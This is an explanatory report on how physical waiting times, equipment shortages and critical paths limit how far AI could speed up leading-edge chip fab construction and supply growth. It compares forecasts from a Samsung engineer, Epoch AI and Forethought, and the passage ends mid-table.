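# Physical and chemical limits on how fast AI can speed up advanced chip manufacturing

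## How an advanced chip factory comes into being and where the time goes

Semiconductor factories, called fabs, turn thin discs of silicon, called wafers, into computer chips. The most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI systems, come from fabs at the leading edge, which here means manufacturing processes at or below 7 nanometres (nm) that print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips under contract for firms such as Nvidia and Apple, is the largest producer. Customers want more of these chips than the fabs can make, and adding supply takes years. Some of that time goes on analysis and planning, which AI could do faster. The rest is spent waiting, for example for concrete to harden, chemical reactions to finish, faults to appear in test runs, and machines to be built. How much AI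 could speed up the growth of chip supply depends on how much of the time is spent waiting, and on which delays determine when new supply arrives.

"AI-driven analysis" here ranges from systems that fabs already run to a hypothetical AI that can do everything a person does at a desk (design, scheduling, purchasing, data analysis, paperwork), only far faster. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) describes software at TSMC that schedules machines, generative AI that looks for better machine settings, and text mining of machine logs. TSMC also uses AI to compare and tune the parameters of newly installed machines, which it says cuts the time needed to validate them and reach high-volume production by more than 20%. The hypothetical AI could direct builders and technicians, but it would not pour concrete or bolt down a machine itself.

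### What happens to a wafer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. Modern designs have up to 100, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. For a typical layer, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical (the resist), and project a pattern onto the coating. They then wash away part of the resist and etch the exposed material underneath. For some layers, they also bombard the wafer with ions to change how well the silicon conducts. The process then repeats for the next layer. Making a chip takes thousands of steps over more than three months, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023).

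Lithography projects the pattern, and the smallest features need an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Inside, droplets of molten tin shoot out at 70 metres per second. According to ASML, one laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a second, much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits the light. Gases absorb this light strongly and glass is opaque to it, as IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Fabs reserve EUV for the most critical layers and print the others with older equipment.

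Every layer of a chip has to line up with the ones below it to within nanometres, and a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A fab with a poor yield supplies few working chips even when all its machines are running, so a finished factory can take many months to become productive.

### From a decision to finished chips

TSMC's Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, is a useful example because the company published dates for it. A fab of this size is built in phases, each a large production facility of its own. According to TSMC's timeline, reproduced by SemiWiki, the company started planning the site with local authorities in June 2022 and began construction that October.

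Four months is quick for the site and permit stage. At Fab 20 in Hsinchu, which also makes 2 nm chips, planning began in November 2019 and construction in October 2022, though TSMC may have chosen to wait. In Arizona, TSMC bought the land in December 2020, more than six months after announcing the fab, according to the Arizona Technology Council's *TSMC announced its Arizona microchip factory 3 years ago*.

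Builders usually start with the foundations and underground works, then put up the concrete and steel shell, then build the interiors, and last install the pipes, power and ventilation that serve the machines, according to Paul Fullam of Jacobs Engineering in Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*. Designers are still drawing the later parts while builders put up the earlier ones. The most important part of the building is the cleanroom, where filters keep the air almost free of particles. The first phase of Fab 22 took 25 months from the start of construction to the arrival of the first machines.

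The fab's owner orders those machines while the building is still going up, since many take a long time to make. A large fab has 2,000 machines, with an average of 50 connections to each for utilities and process supplies, according to Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, as reported by Semiconductor Digest. Technicians install and connect every machine, then put it through qualification, the tests it must pass before production. The manufacturing process as a whole must also qualify. Engineers run wafers, measure the results, change something and run more wafers. Each round is called a learning cycle, and raising the yield takes many of them.

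Fab 22 began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025). That was about a year after the first machines were installed and 40 to 42 months after planning began. Reaching full output takes longer. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that there were "no shortcuts" and that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up.

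A diamond saw cuts the finished wafer into separate chips, and a packaging plant mounts each one on a base that connects it to the rest of a computer. AI processors usually need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of memory. Packaging is the last step for each chip, but the packaging plants can be built at the same time as the fabs. They need to be, because a shortage of packaging capacity would hold back chips from every fab upstream.

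Many other steps overlap. In spring 2025, technicians were installing machines in the first phase of Fab 22, while the second phase had just reached its full height (Taipei Times, 2025). Some months later, TrendForce reported that machines in the second phase were being calibrated, the third phase had had its construction permit since the previous October, and the fourth and fifth had received theirs in July. According to press reports, all five were expected to be operating by the end of 2027. TSMC developed the 2 nm process itself in its laboratories while the buildings were going up.

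Schedules also slip. TSMC's first Arizona fab reached volume production in early 2025, about a year late, and *Epilogue* (2026), a case study of the Arizona project, attributes part of the delay to a shortage of workers. The second fab was under construction in December 2022, when TSMC (2022) planned to start production there in 2026. The building is now complete, and volume production is scheduled for the third quarter of 2027.

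### Four sources of delay

Some steps are slow because a reaction or a physical process takes time. Concrete gains strength as cement reacts with water, and a film grows on a wafer at a rate that depends on the gas, temperature and pressure. For a given material, method and quality standard, a step like this has a time floor, a minimum duration that planning can't reduce. A different cement or gas may have a lower floor, and analysis can help find one.

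Time is also spent waiting in queues. A permit application waits for an official to reach it. Wafers travel in batches, and Tom's Hardware describes 25 of them waiting while a lithography machine exposes them one by one. Better scheduling or a spare machine can shorten a queue, since no physical law sets its length. But fabs want their expensive machines busy nearly all the time, and queues lengthen as machines approach full use, so high output requires some waiting. Atsuyoshi Koike, who heads the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, wants to process wafers one at a time at every step, which would finish each wafer sooner but use the machines somewhat less efficiently.

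A third kind of waiting is burn-in, in which engineers run a new machine for a long stretch, or hold chips at high temperature and voltage, so that weak parts fail before customers depend on them. Finding a fault that appears only after 500 hours of running takes 500 hours, unless harsher stress brings it out sooner or a physical model predicts it well enough to replace the test. The length of the test also depends on how much risk is acceptable, so part of the delay comes from caution.

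A shortage of equipment, by contrast, limits how many fabs can open each year, not how long each one takes. If, to use invented numbers, every new fab needs ten EUV machines and ASML ships 50 a year, five fabs can open each year. If builders put up the shells in half the time, still only five fabs could open each year, and some finished shells would stand empty. Chipmakers at the back of the queue face a long wait for machines, but better scheduling of deliveries only changes who gets them first. More fabs can open only if ASML and its suppliers make more machines, or if fabs get more output from each one.

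Several of these sources can contribute to a single step, and the step's total time seldom shows how much each one adds. According to Exyte's figures, fabs take nearly twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan. Concrete hardens by the same chemistry in both places, so much of the American build time must have some other cause.

### The critical path

Saving time on a step brings the finish date forward only if that step is on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. The cleanroom must be ready before the machines can be installed, and the machines must work before the factory can process wafers. If the cleanroom will be ready in month 25, delivering the machines in month 12 instead of month 18 does not finish the project any sooner.

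A hypothetical 48-month project illustrates how much time faster analysis could save. Each step follows the one before, and analysis and planning take 12 of the 48 months. These numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple and do not come from a real fab.

| Illustration | Analysis and planning | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 12 months | 36 months | 48 months | 1.00 |
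| Analysis ten times faster | 1.2 months | 36 months | 37.2 months | 1.29 |
| Analysis instant | 0 months | 36 months | 36 months | 1.33 |
| Analysis instant, and everything else a quarter shorter | 0 months | 27 months | 27 months | 1.78 |

Making analysis instant would leave 36 months, so the project would run 48/36 = 1.33 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up in analysis would achieve most of that gain, and going faster still would save little more than a month. The gain would be smaller if some of the analysis already overlapped with building. If only six of the twelve months were on the critical path, instant analysis would leave 42 months, and the project would run 1.14 times as fast.

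The last row matters because analysis takes time itself and also affects how well the physical work goes. Crews stand idle when a gas line is not ready for the machine they came to connect, and a forgotten handover between two contractors can delay work by weeks. McKinsey's *Ramping up at warp speed*, from the mid-2010s, estimated that better planning and tracking could cut the time to ramp up a fab by 20%. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* mentions a project that finished eight weeks sooner after managers set up a central system for monitoring progress and risks. McKinsey sells this sort of advice, so its estimates may be generous. The mechanism is still believable, and it raises the question of how much of the 36 months outside the 12 months of desk work is unavoidable, and how much is waiting that a better plan would remove.

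### Long lead times and fast growth

Chip supply can grow quickly even if each fab takes four years, because many fabs can be in progress at once. If a company starts ten fabs a year instead of one, it will still wait four years for the first to open, but it will then open ten a year instead of one.

TSMC is doing something like this. It built or converted nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an earlier average of four. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC planned to raise capacity for 2 nm and the closely related A16 process by 70% a year through 2028. By October the company had nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging facilities in development and expected its annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). These growth rates look high partly because 2 nm entered volume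 production only in late 2025 and is growing from a small base. TSMC's combined capacity for the older 3 nm and 5 nm generations is growing by about 25% a year, which is still fast for capacity that takes several years to add.

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, makes the relation between duration and output exact. For any process that runs steadily, on average:

work in progress = throughput × time in process

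Shortening the time a wafer spends in a fab does not by itself increase throughput, the number of wafers the fab finishes per unit of time. A fab that finishes 1,000 wafers a day, each after 90 days inside, has 90,000 wafers in process. If that time falls to 60 days, the fab has 60,000 in process but still finishes 1,000 a day, as long as its slowest group of machines works at the same pace. Customers get their orders a month earlier, and engineers see experimental results a month earlier, which helps them raise the yield.

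By the same formula, shorter construction projects can raise output. Opening five fabs a year at four years each means having 20 under way at once, with enough skilled crews for 20. If the supply of crews is the limit, and each project shrinks to three years without needing more people at a time, the same crews can open between six and seven fabs a year. If the supply of EUV machines is the limit, the number stays at five.

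A long lead time sets how soon a change of plan can affect chip output. On Wei's figures, a fab that TSMC decided in December 2026 to build would be ready between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029, and would finish ramping up between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Starting ten fabs instead of one would not change those dates.

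## The case that AI would speed chip supply only slightly

John Coleman, an engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States, doubts that even a very capable AI would speed up the growth of chip supply much. In *John Coleman's Shortform*, written for the online forum LessWrong in late 2025 or early 2026, he considers what would happen if an AI that does all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed arrived tomorrow. He expects that leading-edge capacity would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year instead of 14%, and that capacity for chips of every kind would grow by 8.4% to 9.1% a year instead of 7%.

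### A Samsung engineer's forecast

The 14% baseline is a projection by SEMI, a chip industry trade association. Coleman thinks AI would increase that growth rate by 20% to 30%, bringing it to between 16.8% and 18.2%.

| | Growth per year | Capacity after 3 years (start = 1) | Capacity after 10 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 1.48 | 3.7 | 5.3 years |
| Growth rate 20% higher | 16.8% | 1.59 | 4.7 | 4.5 years |
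| Growth rate 30% higher | 18.2% | 1.65 | 5.3 | 4.1 years |

At the top of the range, capacity after three years is 1.65 times the starting level instead of 1.48, or about 11% more. Without the AI, the industry would reach that level ten months later. Coleman's forecast covers only the next two or three years, so the ten-year column is based on the assumption that the faster growth lasts.

He admits that the 20-30% is a guess, based on his own experience and on reading about how long fabs take to expand. He did not calculate it from the delays he lists. He is 70-80% confident in his account of the bottlenecks and much less confident in his assumptions about what AI could do. He also points out that chipmakers keep secret many of the numbers a better forecast would need. He used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 heavily for the research and writing, and says he checked every line. However, he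 gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a year in some places, which is correct, and about 65 a quarter in others.

The baseline is also uncertain. It looks low compared with TSMC's expansion of its 3 nm and 5 nm generations, which is 25% a year, although TSMC is only one company. Applying Coleman's uplift to 25% would give 30% to 32.5%. The two baselines differ by more than the effect he expects from AI.

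### What AI could and could not speed up

Coleman expects AI to take over most of the desk work in a fab. It could search for better machine settings, trace defects to their causes (Coleman's own job), design facilities, plan construction and logistics, and improve technician training. He supposes that engineers' work might go 100 to 1,000 times faster, which would remove desk work as a limit. But his forecast is almost the same for a 10-fold speedup as for a 1,000-fold one, because he thinks other things limit growth.

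Coleman puts the lead time for an EUV machine, from order to delivery, at 12 to 18 months. Assembly takes four or five of those months, and assembly and set-up in the fab together take seven to nine months. He argues that even if AI did all of ASML's design and planning, the company's suppliers would still need time to grind more optics and build more parts.

Wafer processing time is another limit. A single run through the fab can take months, and leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of such runs to bring a new process to a good yield. AI could analyse each run almost immediately, but Coleman doubts that simulation could replace the runs. Concrete also has to cure, dust has to settle in the cleanroom, and new equipment takes weeks or months to burn in.

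He estimates a saving in months only for construction. Building a fab takes 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and he thinks better scheduling and coordination could save three to six months.

A saving of this kind raises capacity once, after which growth returns to its previous rate. If every fab opened six months sooner, capacity on any given date would be what it would otherwise have been six months later, or about 7% higher at 14% annual growth. To sustain faster growth, the industry would have to equip more fabs each year, which takes more EUV machines. If each machine supports the same amount of capacity, growth that is 20% to 30% faster would require 78 to 85 new machines in the first year instead of 65.

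The timing of fab projects also supports Coleman's forecast for the next two or three years, even if he is wrong about chemistry and yield. Because new fabs take years to build, most of the leading-edge capacity that will open in the next two years is already under construction. An AI that arrived tomorrow could help owners install machines and improve yield faster at those sites, but it would be too late to change the number of sites.

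Coleman shows that many steps have a minimum duration, but not that they take close to that minimum now, which weakens his argument. By his figures, assembly takes less than half of the 12 to 18 months between ordering an EUV machine and receiving it. The rest is spent making the parts and waiting for a place in ASML's production schedule, and he does not say how long each takes. Suppliers could shorten the wait by making more parts at once, but a mirror that takes months to polish would still take months. How far AI could raise growth depends on how much of the time is waiting and how much is production, which differs from step to step.

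### Why humanoid robots would add little

Coleman's forecast already allows for humanoid robots. He thinks human researchers would be very unlikely to develop capable ones within ten years, but he concludes that his forecast would hardly change even if they were available tomorrow.

One reason is that leading-edge fabs need few people to handle wafers. Soft Machines' *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*, an essay on a technology blog, says that chip fabs are among the most automated factories in existence and that a wafer goes through hundreds of steps without anyone touching it. Purpose-built robots already carry the wafers between machines, and humanoid robots would do this more slowly and less reliably.

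For the remaining work, maintenance and repair, Coleman worries about reliability, because a robot that fits the wrong one of two similar seals could cause enormous losses. Fab owners would want at least months of testing before they trusted robots with such work. He estimates that even perfectly reliable robots would raise production by less than 1%, through fewer ruined wafers and better yield.

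He does not think the shortage of technicians will be a lasting constraint. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, projects that 39% of technician jobs in chip factories may be vacant by 2030. But entry-level courses take eight to ten weeks, and a full qualification takes about two years. Money and better teaching could fill the gap sooner than manufacturers could build millions of robots.

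This reasoning is convincing for a fab that is already running, but less so for building new fabs and making their equipment. A shortage of workers helped to delay TSMC's first Arizona fab. Robots that could weld pipes, connect machines or assemble parts for ASML would affect how much new capacity opens, which matters more for growth than a 1% gain at existing fabs. Coleman mentions construction only briefly, as another job in which robots would have to be proven.

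### Five findings that would change Coleman's mind

Coleman lists the evidence that would persuade him that AI could speed up chip manufacturing significantly:

- AI predicts yield accurately without physical wafer runs.
- ASML goes from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, despite the limits on its suppliers.
- AI finds a way to bring concrete to full strength in hours instead of weeks without weakening the structure.
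- AI discovers a way of printing nanometre-scale patterns that needs no EUV light, and manufacturers can quickly produce the equipment in quantity.
- Historical cases turn up, for instance in aerospace or pharmaceuticals, in which automation removed the need for repeated physical trials in a complex system.

He sees no plausible path to any of the breakthroughs. The list is useful because he names in advance what would count against him, but his forecast would fail at a much lower ASML output than his test requires. To pass the test, ASML would have to triple its output in two years. About 85 machines a year would be enough to support the top of his range, and 130 would put growth well above it while still failing the test. The concrete test has the opposite problem, because concrete that hardened in hours would take only a few weeks off a project that lasts years. AI could pass that test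 and the forecast would still be almost as accurate.

The ASML and yield tests are more informative because they concern how many fabs can open and how long each takes to become productive.

### Lead times that grow with scale

Coleman starts from the current growth rate and asks how much AI would add. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI, expect that growth to slow. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), they estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time, which is the time from planning an AI model to releasing it.

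This is because larger projects require slower kinds of expansion. A company can rent a few hundred graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that most AI systems run on, within days. If it wants millions, someone may have to build a power station or a fab first.

| Main constraint | An AI company's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
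| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1-2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2-3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4-5 years |

The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion. That is roughly a year for each of the four tenfold steps, though the last step alone adds about two years.

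Edelman and Ho allow two years to upgrade a fab, with 12 to 18 months for delivery of the equipment, much of it from ASML, and the rest for installation and ramp-up. For a new fab, they start from American construction times of two and a half to three years and add time for permits and other preparation. They assume that new fabs become necessary at around $300 billion of investment, because that much could require tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs. In 2024 TSMC produced only one to two million H100s, then Nvidia's main AI processor.

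Long lead times alone do not slow growth, since companies can have many projects under way at once, so Edelman and Ho's argument depends on investors being cautious. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to fund expansion in steps of perhaps tenfold, and to see what each step earns before they pay for the next.

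In a simplified version of this reasoning, investors expand compute tenfold in each round and finish one round before starting the next. If the lead time is L years, compute grows by a factor of 10^(1/L) a year, which is 3.2 for a lead time of two years, 2.2 for three, 1.8 for four and 1.6 for five. An AI that shortened every round from five years to four would therefore raise the annual growth factor from 1.6 to 1.8. Shorter lead times would help more than they do in Coleman's account, but growth would still be slower than it was when expansion meant buying more GPUs.

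Edelman and Ho apply their estimate to OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster of AI processors would arrive around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year. The delay is about five years because they let delays accumulate as compute grows. An extra year per tenfold increase would alone add less than two years, since $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion.

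Edelman and Ho raise several doubts about their own argument. Investors might not need to wait for a finished product if better benchmarks, or better models of AI's economic value, could predict its returns. Companies can also build faster when they try hard enough: xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects typically take one to two years. A government could spend heavily to speed things up, and firms can apply for permits before they have the money to build. Robots and AI-optimised designs might shorten construction further, although Edelman and Ho call this very speculative. They also allow that each tenfold step might add only four months "instead of 8 months", but the 8-month figure does not match their headline estimate of around a year. They still expect lead times to stay long enough to cause a slowdown.

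### What investors have done since

The slowdown had not arrived by late 2026. Edelman and Ho based their 2.2-fold growth figure for OpenAI on its compute spending, which has since grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

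Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also kept growing, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (October 2026). Epoch AI sees some signs of slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies was on course to reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

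Investors have been less cautious than Edelman and Ho expected. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Anthropic later signed far larger contracts, according to the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Such contracts can bring in capacity over several years, so the total is not comparable with a year's spending. Still, the companies involved committed to new investments before earlier ones had paid off.

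AI companies have also had room to expand without waiting for new fabs. The computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, while leading-edge capacity is growing by 14% a year on SEMI's projection, or by about 25% in TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm generations. Even if capacity grows by 25%, computing power has to double each year through other means, such as better chips or a larger share of wafers for AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 as advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor, rather than the processors themselves.

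Some of this room will run out, because AI cannot take more than all of the leading-edge wafers. After that, its supply can grow only through better chips, higher yield and more fab capacity. AI companies face a similar limit. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15-20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. Once their share can no longer grow, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

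The build-out of AI data centres shows early signs of strain. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations. The size of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, but none of the projects Epoch AI tracks was due to set a new record between July 2026 and October 2027. The gap may only mean that some projects are still secret, and two much larger sites are due soon after it.

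The new-fab stage has the longest lead time in Edelman and Ho's estimates, and the test of it is only beginning, because the fabs that TSMC began in 2026 will not finish ramping up until 2029 at the earliest.

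## The case that AI could shorten the delays or grow without new chips

Coleman takes most lead times in chipmaking as given, and Edelman and Ho expect them to lengthen as projects grow. Other researchers think most of the delay comes from cost, caution and a lack of skilled workers, so very capable AI would shorten the lead times. Others accept the lead times but think AI could keep improving without new fabs, through better software on existing chips.

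### Better chips and more chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a detailed case for shorter delays. It describes three feedback loops in which better AI does more of the work that leads to even better AI. It distinguishes chip technology (making better chips) from chip production (making more chips).

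| Feedback loop | What AI would take over | Delay at the start | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on training methods, data and ways of running models | About 3 months, less for changes to a finished model | Training a new model |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months | Bringing the technology into fabs and making a stock of new chips |
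| Chip production | Building and running fabs, with robots doing the physical work | Years | Building new fabs |

A new chip design can go into production within weeks if existing fabs can make it, but the new chips take much longer to become a large share of all chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled about once a year. An improvement to EUV machines takes effect more slowly because ASML has to build the improved machines and chipmakers have to install them.

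Better chips can add computing power without more fabs. If a new design does twice as much computing per wafer, AI companies gain as much as they would from twice as many wafers of the old design. Davidson and colleagues think chip technology could improve about a millionfold before reaching physical limits, and that production could grow about another 100,000-fold on Earth. But growth in the wafer supply depends mainly on chip production, which they expect to be the slowest feedback loop.

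They expect the delays to shrink. AI would automate the quickest kinds of research first, and the resulting better AI would find ways, such as new techniques for building fabs, to speed up the slower kinds. In their fastest scenario, within months, software progress alone has the same effect as a millionfold increase in computing power. The resulting AI then cuts the delays in chip technology and chip production before those feedback loops begin.

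They estimate about an 80% chance that chip production could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, and if the robots also improve, each doubling takes less time than the last. The 80% is the chance that this loop speeds up eventually, so the first round could still take many years.

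### Delays that come from cost, caution and scarce labour

Many steps take much longer than physics and chemistry require because equipment and skilled people are expensive. Fabs let wafers queue to keep their machines busy, suppliers avoid building spare capacity that would stand empty in a slump, and chipmakers run long tests because a bad batch would cost them more than the wait. If AI and robots made equipment and skilled work cheap, these companies could afford spare machines, round-the-clock crews, and enough measurement to catch faults sooner. None of this would require faster chemical reactions, though AI might also find faster materials and methods.

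Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, try to put numbers on the effect of abundant labour. They begin with human workers, whom AI could watch through phone cameras and microphones, advise in real time and coordinate across large projects. They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold:

- about twofold from bringing workers close to the level of the best
- about threefold from running organisations better
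- about twofold from office workers who move to manual jobs once AI does their old ones

The product is 12, rounded to 10. The twofold gain for individual workers is based partly on studies in which a firm's very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The threefold gain is roughly the productivity gap between top and average firms.

The estimate fits advanced chipmaking poorly, because TSMC and ASML are already among the best-run manufacturers. Building contractors and smaller suppliers probably have more room to improve, and extra workers would help where labor is scarce, as it was at TSMC's Arizona site. But a tenfold rise in output could also come from running ten times as many projects, with each taking as long as before.

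Once robots can do all physical work, they can also build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, although they settle on "a few years" in their appendix. In one of their calculations, American manufacturing uses physical capital worth about two years of the value it adds. If factories produced only more factories and equipment, they could double that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might then shorten the time by a factor of two to four.

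They acknowledge that building faster is expensive, and that doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which they think probably requires much better technology. They also warn that any type of factory, machine or infrastructure that improves more slowly than robots could hold back growth. EUV machines are an obvious candidate for this kind of bottleneck.

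Before robots can help to build fabs, someone has to build the robot factories. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot output cannot grow much faster than it does now until new factories open. High-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, but that is 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

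### Factories, ships and a data centre built in a hurry

Davidson and Hadshar cite precedents for fast growth. Some ambitious factories, such as Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, have been built in less than a year. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years, which is about 41% a year, compared with 25% for TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity. These growth rates are weaker evidence for what chipmaking could achieve, because many companies could make solar panels and phones and buy the production equipment from several suppliers, whereas only one company makes EUV machines.

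Wartime shipbuilding offers better support for their view. In the Second World War, American shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, from about 230 days to 42. Steel remained just as hard to weld, but the yards saved time by building large sections in parallel, repeating one design and training many new workers. Abundant AI and robots might do the same for a fab.

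However, the planners also gave the ships an old-fashioned steam engine, because the factories that made modern turbines and gears were busy with warships. They avoided the most specialised part by accepting a slower ship. Chipmakers have less freedom to make such substitutions. They can print fine features without EUV by exposing a layer several times with older machines, but this adds steps to a process that already takes months.

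The most striking recent case is the Colossus data centre in Memphis, which xAI built in 122 days. xAI moved into an existing factory, so it did not have to construct a building. It installed about 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, which TSMC had made in fabs that were already running. That was between 5% and 10% of the H100s TSMC produced in 2024, few enough for one determined buyer to obtain while others waited.

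Colossus shows that money and urgency can remove most of the usual delay from a data centre. It is weak evidence about fabs, because xAI skipped the slowest part of the supply chain. If every AI company built data centres in 122 days, chip supply would not grow, and the companies would run short sooner.

### Progress on the chips that already exist

On the software-only view, AI could improve quickly even if fabs still take years to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. They expect AI to do most AI research within a few years. If expert-level AI systems cost about as much to run as today's, one leading company's chips could support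 the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

Whether automated AI research would accelerate progress depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists summarise this with a number, r. If r is above 1, research labour grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty, and progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Davidson's own estimate is lower. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he thought in March 2025 that the most likely result was three years of progress in one year, and that ten was possible.

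The loop in which AI speeds up AI research does not seem to sustain itself yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that it would do so only if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, though it has been rising.

The main dispute is over how much a limited supply of chips would hold back experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and adding researchers does not add chips. The researchers might choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones. Or they might find that ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and have to wait for time on a large cluster.

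In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI companies divided their spending between researchers and computing power from 2014 to 2024. They used this data to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when their relative price changes. Extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but the shortage eventually holds them back if it is below 1.

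Whitfill and Wu's first model estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing at 2.58, which implies that researchers could keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips. Their second model counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave an estimate of -0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a million more AI researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and had to assume that every company's research computing was one third of its training computing in every year. The estimates depend so much on the choice of model that they leave the question open.

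The historical record doesn't settle whether AI could keep improving without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But the computing power available for experiments also grew enormously over those years, and they point out that progress in algorithms has depended on that growth. If it still does, delays in building fabs will eventually slow software progress too. Otherwise, AI could advance a long way while the number of wafers grew at its usual pace, and might then help to shorten the delays.

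### How the length of a loop limits growth

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the time it takes to complete a feedback loop matters more than most models allow. He calls this the generation time and writes it T_n, the time taken by the nth round. The first n rounds together take

t_n = T_1 + T_2 + ... + T_n

For chip production, one round would mean building fabs, making chips in them, and using AI that runs on those chips to build the next fabs. A round now takes three to five years, based on Wei's figures for construction and ramp-up.

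Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI doing the research behind faster computers. If AI runs twice as fast after each doubling of computer speed, it might need half as long to achieve the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, all the doublings together take no more than 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years, however many there are. The table compares this with a case in which each doubling takes at least a year.

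| Round | Computing power afterwards (start = 1) | Finished, if each round takes half as long as the last | Finished, if no round takes less than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
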